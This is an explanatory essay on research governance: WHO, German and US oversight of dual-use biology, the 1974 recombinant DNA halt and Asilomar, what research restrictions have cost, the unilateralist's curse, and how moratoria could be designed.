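WHO's 2022 framework gives governments, funders, institutions, publishers and scientists principles and practical tools, which WHO expects each country to adapt to its own laws and resources. The framework bans no experiments, and WHO has no power to stop any. Because it covers biosafety, laboratory security and the oversight of dual-use research together, a country with well-run laboratories may discover that nobody there is responsible for considering misuse. Most countries have no national oversight of dual-use research, so even a voluntary framework could be a large improvement for them.

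WHO asks people to consider both risks and benefits but does not set a limit on acceptable risk. Two governments could follow its advice carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same experiment. This flexibility lets governments account for their different circumstances, but a virus that escaped in the more permissive country could infect people in both.

Germany's constitution protects freedom of research, and scientists there have largely kept control of decisions about misuse. In 2014 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, recommended a law requiring scientists to consult a national commission before starting dual-use research of concern. The government did not pass one, and the German Research Foundation, the country's largest research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, instead asked institutions to set up their own *committees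 for ethics in security-relevant research*. More than a hundred institutions now have a committee or a contact person.

The committees cover every subject, from virology to computer science and the social sciences. They mainly consider research whose results somebody could directly misuse to do serious harm. A researcher who is worried about a project can consult the committee, which weighs the risks against the benefits and may suggest changes. It generally gives advice, and the researcher remains responsible for the decision. The foundation and the academy expect scientists to give up a project if its risks are indefensible, even if it is legal.

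Germany relies on advice to prevent misuse, of which there are almost no records to learn from, but it has binding rules to prevent accidents, which are better documented. Laboratories need official permission to work with dangerous pathogens, and separate laws govern genetic engineering. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service found no general federal law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties. The closest thing is a programme that controls who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins.

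### Who has to prove what?

The frameworks differ most when nobody knows how dangerous or useful a study will be.

| | What needs review? | Who makes the decision? | What if the benefit is uncertain? | What if the danger is uncertain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework of 2017 | Work likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous | The funding agency, after a departmental review | Counts against the study | No review unless officials expect a dangerous pathogen |
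| US policy of 2026 | Work on any harmful agent that could lead to one of seven outcomes and serious consequences | The funding agency, after advice from one national panel | Possible vaccines and drugs count, but it is unclear how much | Review if the likelihood is non-trivial, a ban if it is "substantial" |
| WHO framework of 2022 | Each country decides | Each country decides | Weighed case by case | Weighed case by case |
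| German committees | Work whose results somebody could directly misuse to do serious harm | Usually the researcher, after advice | The study may still go ahead | The study may usually go ahead |

The German model puts most of the burden of proof on people who want to stop a study. This suits research in most fields, where the likely harm is small and the benefits may take decades to appear, but it is a poor fit for an experiment that could start a pandemic. The committee's members work at the same institution as the researcher, and no one represents the people who could die in a pandemic. A committee that only advises also can't stop a researcher who is sure the critics are wrong, as Fouchier was.

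The 2026 US policy puts much more of the burden on researchers, who have to classify their own work and who suffer if they classify it wrongly or if the government is late in setting up the panel. It is fair to ask researchers to show that their work is safe enough if it could start a pandemic. But because the policy covers nearly every microbe, many researchers whose work could not start a pandemic have to do the same. Officials could limit the burden to work that could start one by publishing examples of studies that do and do not need review. Gillum and colleagues' participants asked for practical examples in 2024, before the government wrote an even broader policy.

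The 2017 framework was best at dealing with uncertain benefits, because it required reviewers to ask whether a safer method would work equally well, which they could often answer without putting a value on the knowledge. The 2026 policy calls for researchers to modify dangerous experiments but contains no such explicit test. Gillum and colleagues report an objection to relying on this test: virologists have found that safer stand-ins often differ from dangerous viruses in how they infect people or survive outside the body. Where that is true, reviewers would still have to decide whether the knowledge was worth the danger.

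None of the frameworks does much to reduce uncertainty about the danger itself, although better evidence could improve every later decision. Two changes in the United States might help. The new panel must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which would let outsiders see how it interprets "substantial risk". In August 2026, NIH published a draft biosafety policy with templates for reporting laboratory incidents. If laboratories used the templates consistently, reviewers could estimate the chance of an accident from better data than the four infections available to Lipsitch and Inglesby.

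None of these frameworks claims that biology is nearly complete, and a rule for stopping dangerous experiments does not have to. WHO and the German institutions leave each study to be judged separately, so they do not have to claim in general that some knowledge is not worth its danger. The US government does make such a claim about the category of research it bans, and makes it before anyone has seen the proposals. It has to review the policy at least every four years. It instructed reviewers to consider new risks from scientific advances and problems in applying the rules, but did not mention the possibility that the banned research might have become more useful.

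## Do halts work, what do they cost, and what can be done instead?

Reviewers usually judge one study at a time, but sometimes scientists or governments stop a whole line of research while they decide what to do, as the US government did when it paused some virus funding in 2014. The best-known halt is the one biologists called on their own research in 1974. Some people cite it as evidence that pauses work, and others as evidence that scientists had no reason to be afraid.

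### The halt of 1974

In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to object to an experiment. Berg's laboratory planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer among people. Berg asked other scientists for their views and then postponed that part of the work (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

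By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), scientists began phoning Berg for materials, and he found they often had not thought about the risks at all. In June 1973, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg.

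In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. They asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria. The halt would last until people understood the hazards better or could stop the new molecules from spreading, and an international meeting early in 1975 would discuss what to do next.

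*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that every laboratory observed this request, although nobody could enforce it. One likely reason is that very few people were doing such work at the time, according to the microbiologist Michael Imperiale in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025).

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the halt without detailed restrictions, and complained that scientists could not even measure the risks. On the third evening, lawyers explained who might be liable if somebody fell ill. One of them, Alexander Capron, told the scientists that they were "not competent" to weigh the risks against the benefits, because that was a decision for society. The organisers wrote a statement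 overnight, and only four or five people voted against it the next day.

The statement replaced the halt with containment. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises the statement's two principles: scientists should consider containment when they design an experiment, and should match it to the estimated risk. An NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the meeting, and NIH issued full guidelines in 1976.

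The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. There were also three levels of *biological containment*, the use of organisms that can hardly live outside the laboratory. At the middle level, scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside. The guidelines still prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

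### How NIH loosened the rules

NIH made its first substantial changes to its recombinant DNA guidelines at the end of 1978. It also set up a procedure for further changes, which required it to publish each proposal at least 30 days before its committee discussed it in public. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), in January 1980 NIH lowered the containment required for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 per cent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines.

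David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed that year to make the rules voluntary. In February 1982 the committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH money. Congress never passed a law on the subject, although its members had introduced 16 bills by 1978.

The halt lasted about seven months, but the strict rules that replaced it lasted almost four years, so the rules probably caused most of the delay to research. Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it issued them, points out that they were hard to loosen sooner partly because scientists had restricted the experiments that could have shown whether the work was dangerous.

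### Did the halt work, or was the fear mistaken?

No recombinant DNA experiment is known to have caused an epidemic. That could be because the precautions worked or because there was no danger to guard against. The years after 1981 help show which, because scientists then did most of their experiments under few or no special rules. By 1995, Berg and Singer wrote, scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. If one experiment in 100,000 had caused a noticeable outbreak, a million would have caused about ten. The fear was therefore mistaken about ordinary experiments, and the halt probably prevented little or no harm from them.

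The scientists may still have been right to stop. Fredrickson thinks that anyone judging the Asilomar meeting should ignore both the absence of disasters and the later benefits, because nobody there could have known about either. By that standard, a seven-month delay to work out how to proceed was reasonable. The later rules are harder to defend, at least after a 1977 meeting where experts concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut bacterium.

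The good safety record also does not measure the risk of misuse, which the organisers left out of the discussion. The historian Matthew Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, notes that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme and that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. The record also does not show that it is safe to make a dangerous virus more contagious, because few of those millions of experiments involved anything similar.

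Scientists also complied less once they had more to gain. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules while racing to clone the insulin gene.

### The fiftieth anniversary

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025. One of the organisers, the historian Luis Campos, told them that people remember the 1975 meeting as a model of self-government, a needless disruption of science, or an elite's attempt to escape regulation (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

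In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) partly accept two of these accounts. They think the fears were "greatly overstated" but call the guidelines a success, because scientists proceeded carefully and relaxed the rules as they learned more. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) is closer to the third. He argues that self-regulation protected scientists' independence in the short run but eventually made the public distrust them.

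Some evidence supports Hurlbut's suspicion. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the halt. Cobb thinks that if the application had become known before or during the meeting, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. But a selfish motive would not make the containment rules less effective.

The 2025 participants published 27 separate "entreaties" instead of agreeing on a joint statement. Each entreaty needed support from only a tenth of those attending. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts these with the earlier statement, in which scientists promised to restrain themselves and so gave NIH something it could turn into rules. In the entreaties, the participants ask other people to act, and nobody is bound to do so. According to Cobb, the participants hardly discussed gain-of-function research, although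 the organisers had specifically raised it. Imperiale doubts that anyone could repeat the 1975 meeting, because the tools are now cheap and widespread.

Some rules from that period outlasted the fears behind them. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2025), which favours genetic engineering, complains that developers of engineered crops still face long and expensive safety assessments simply because they used modern molecular methods. Berg and Singer made a similar complaint thirty years earlier, pointing out that conventional breeding can also introduce unknown genetic changes. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that also covers natural pathogens and requires less paperwork for low-risk research.

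### What have restrictions cost?

In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that restricted who could work with listed pathogens and toxins, called *select agents*, and required tighter security. In a 2010 study of the effects, M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list, as a control.

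Research on both select agents, anthrax and Ebola, grew, with more papers, more authors and more collaboration between institutions. But the number of papers per million dollars of US funding fell from 17 to about 3 for anthrax and from 14 to about 6 for Ebola. Authors also entered and left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

The fall in papers per dollar may exaggerate the burden of the laws, because the government had also begun spending far more on defence against biological attacks. Suppose funding rises tenfold and the number of papers rises fourfold. Papers per dollar then fall by 60 per cent, even if the only reason is that new laboratories take years to produce results.

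In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed, because he did not want public money to encourage the destruction of more embryos. Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick reported in 2006 that the American share of papers in the field had fallen from about a third in 2002 to a quarter in 2004.

A falling share might only mean that other countries were catching up, so Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern compared how American and foreign scientists built on earlier discoveries, before and after the change, in this field and in similar ones. In 2012 they estimated that American output had been 35 to 40 per cent below the level expected without the change. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. The later recovery came mainly from elite universities and from Americans working with foreign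 partners, so scientists with fewer connections probably suffered most.

The effect of the 1996 Dickey Amendment on gun violence research is harder to measure. Congress forbade the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to promote gun control and took $2.6 million from its budget, the amount the agency had spent on gun research the year before. The agency therefore had good reason to interpret the amendment's vague wording cautiously.

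In 2017 David Stark and Nigam Shah compared research on 30 leading causes of death in the United States over about a decade from 2004. Based on the number of deaths, they expected gun violence to have received $1.4 billion in federal research funding. It received $22 million, or 1.6 per cent of that, and scientists published 4.5 per cent of the expected number of papers. But the comparison has no figures from before 1996, so it can't show how much of the gap the amendment caused. Falls received even less money relative to the deaths they caused, and Congress had not singled them out.

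None of these studies measured the harm that the restriction prevented. Dias and colleagues could not count anthrax thefts that never happened, so their figures would be the same whether the law prevented one attack or none. Furman and colleagues did not estimate how many embryos the funding limits saved, and people disagree about whether destroying an embryo is a harm at all. Supporters of the Dickey Amendment wanted to stop officials from campaigning with public money, and Stark and Shah did not measure that either. The studies also leave out what patients and the public lost, because a count of missing papers can't show which of them would have saved lives.

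### Ten laboratories and one mistake

A voluntary halt can fail if a single laboratory goes ahead. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too risky. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The *unilateralist's curse* is that when each member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for everyone, even if they all mean well.

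Suppose ten laboratories consider a dangerous experiment, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or 40 per cent. With fifty laboratories it would be 92 per cent. This assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same safety test, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance would be only 5 per cent.

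Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a scientist who wants to go ahead should weigh the others' views, for example by accepting a majority vote. If the ten laboratories judge independently, the chance that six or more of them wrongly call the experiment safe is about 3 in a million.

The same arithmetic applies when any one body can forbid useful research. If a worthwhile experiment needs ten approvals, and each reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is again 40 per cent. In 1976, after Harvard proposed a new laboratory for genetic research, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggested that the scientists might create a monster. The city council voted for a three-month moratorium, although NIH had just issued its guidelines.

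The council then asked a group of residents, including a nun and an engineer, to study the question. They heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and the city followed their advice to make the NIH guidelines local law. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that such local rules allowed the biotechnology industry to operate around Boston, which now has the world's densest cluster of such companies. The city's veto did limited damage because it was short and led to an inquiry.

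Reviewers can decide by majority vote when an experiment's worst result is a wasted grant. If an experiment could start a pandemic, it is reasonable to let one worried reviewer delay it, as long as the others can examine that reviewer's reasons and eventually overrule the delay.

### What if the work moves elsewhere?

When Clancy modelled a year without science, he assumed that it would stop everywhere, but real restrictions apply only within particular jurisdictions. In 2022 Hank Greely told New Humanist that human embryonic stem cell research was a felony in South Dakota, while a California state agency was giving out hundreds of millions of dollars for it. He advised stem cell researchers to do the work in California. That helps the researchers, but it doesn't satisfy someone who objects to destroying embryos wherever it happens.

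If a ban pushes dangerous research into less safe laboratories, the added risk there can cancel the ban's benefit. Suppose a country bans 100 laboratory-years of work, each with a 0.02 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. Without the ban, the expected number of pandemics from this work is 0.02. If 60 of those laboratory-years end and the other 40 move to places where the chance is 0.05 per cent, the expected number is still 0.02.

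Research does not always move elsewhere when it is halted, however. In 1974 scientists in other countries joined the halt, and Berg's group had sought their support from the beginning. Private money is also less likely to replace public money when the work offers little prospect of profit. Investors could hope to profit from stem cells, but Cobb points out that gain-of-function research on viruses has no commercial implications. A government that stops paying for such research may stop much of it.

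### Alternatives to a halt

Scientists can sometimes answer the same question with a safer experiment. To study how a dangerous virus enters human cells, for example, they can use a harmless virus that cannot reproduce and carries one of the dangerous virus's surface proteins. This greatly reduces the risk from an accident, because a virus that escaped could not spread. The method fails when the substitute behaves differently from the real virus, and the findings could still help somebody who wanted to do harm.

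Containment also reduces the risk of accidents. Roy Curtiss, who had stopped some of his own experiments in 1974, later led the team that made the first *E. coli* strain weak enough for NIH's middle level of biological containment. Unlike a locked door, a weakened strain gives some protection even if a worker makes a mistake. But containment doesn't prevent misuse, and it doesn't apply to organisms that scientists want to release. For example, researchers are now considering bacteria that would live in concrete and repair its cracks, which would have to survive outside a laboratory.

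Another approach is protective research first. Before the vote at the Asilomar meeting, the virologist Andrew Lewis wrote a minority report, which only he signed, saying that scientists should not combine DNA from animal viruses until they had developed safer carriers for it. Developing a vaccine or a test for infection first can reduce the damage from accidents and misuse. This approach fails when nobody can develop the protection without first making the dangerous organism, or when there is too much to protect, as with mirror bacteria in forests and oceans.

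Funders can also approve a project in stages and look at the results of each stage before allowing the next. This reduces the risk of accidents if early results reveal a danger, but it doesn't help if the first dangerous step could itself cause the disaster. Reviewers may also find it harder to refuse each time, as the researchers put more money and years into the project, so reviewers should say at the start what result would end it.

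Restricting the release of results or materials mainly protects against misuse and careless use. In 1971 Lewis was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients acknowledged the possible hazards and agreed to take precautions. Watson listed ways to force him to hand over the viruses. NIH eventually adopted Lewis's idea of a signed agreement, but Fredrickson reports that a number of researchers did not keep to it. Such restrictions depend on every recipient complying, and they come too late to prevent an accident in the laboratory that made the material.

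Several of these measures can work together, but none helps much if the knowledge itself is dangerous and one copy is enough to spread it. In that case, scientists may have to stop before they obtain that knowledge.

### What should a moratorium specify?

People who call for a moratorium should say exactly which experiments it covers. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, some American state legislators wrote bans so loosely that the bans would have applied to the birth of identical twins, as Greely pointed out in 1998. The 1974 letter was much better because a biologist could read its two categories and know whether to stop.

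They should also give the reason, so that scientists can tell what change would make the work acceptable. If the worry is that bacteria will escape, for example, scientists can look for bacteria that cannot survive outside the lab.

A moratorium needs an end date because it delays the benefits of research. Suppose a line of research is worth 10 a month but has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a net loss of 5,000. The expected loss is 100. If scientists could use a pause to find out for certain whether the danger was real, it would be worth waiting up to ten months. If they had only an even chance of detecting a real danger, it would be worth waiting up to five. If nobody studies the danger during the pause, the research will resume with the same risk as before.

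An end date is not enough if people can renew the moratorium without defending it. The Dickey Amendment was part of an annual spending law, so Congress had to pass it again each year, and did so for more than two decades before clarifying what it meant.

A moratorium should specify what evidence would end it, who will collect that evidence and who will judge it. Scientists must also be able to collect the evidence without doing the forbidden experiments, or the moratorium could never end. Under the 1974 letter, the halt could end once scientists either understood the hazards better or had a method of preventing the molecules from spreading, and they could work on the method during the halt.

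For most kinds of research, a moratorium should lapse on its end date, even if the evidence has not yet arrived, unless somebody makes a new case for it. Otherwise officials can prolong it by doing nothing, as may be happening to the projects that NIH suspended in 2025. A limit on something irreversible, such as the release of a mirror organism, should stay in place until the evidence arrives, with a fixed date for reviewing it.
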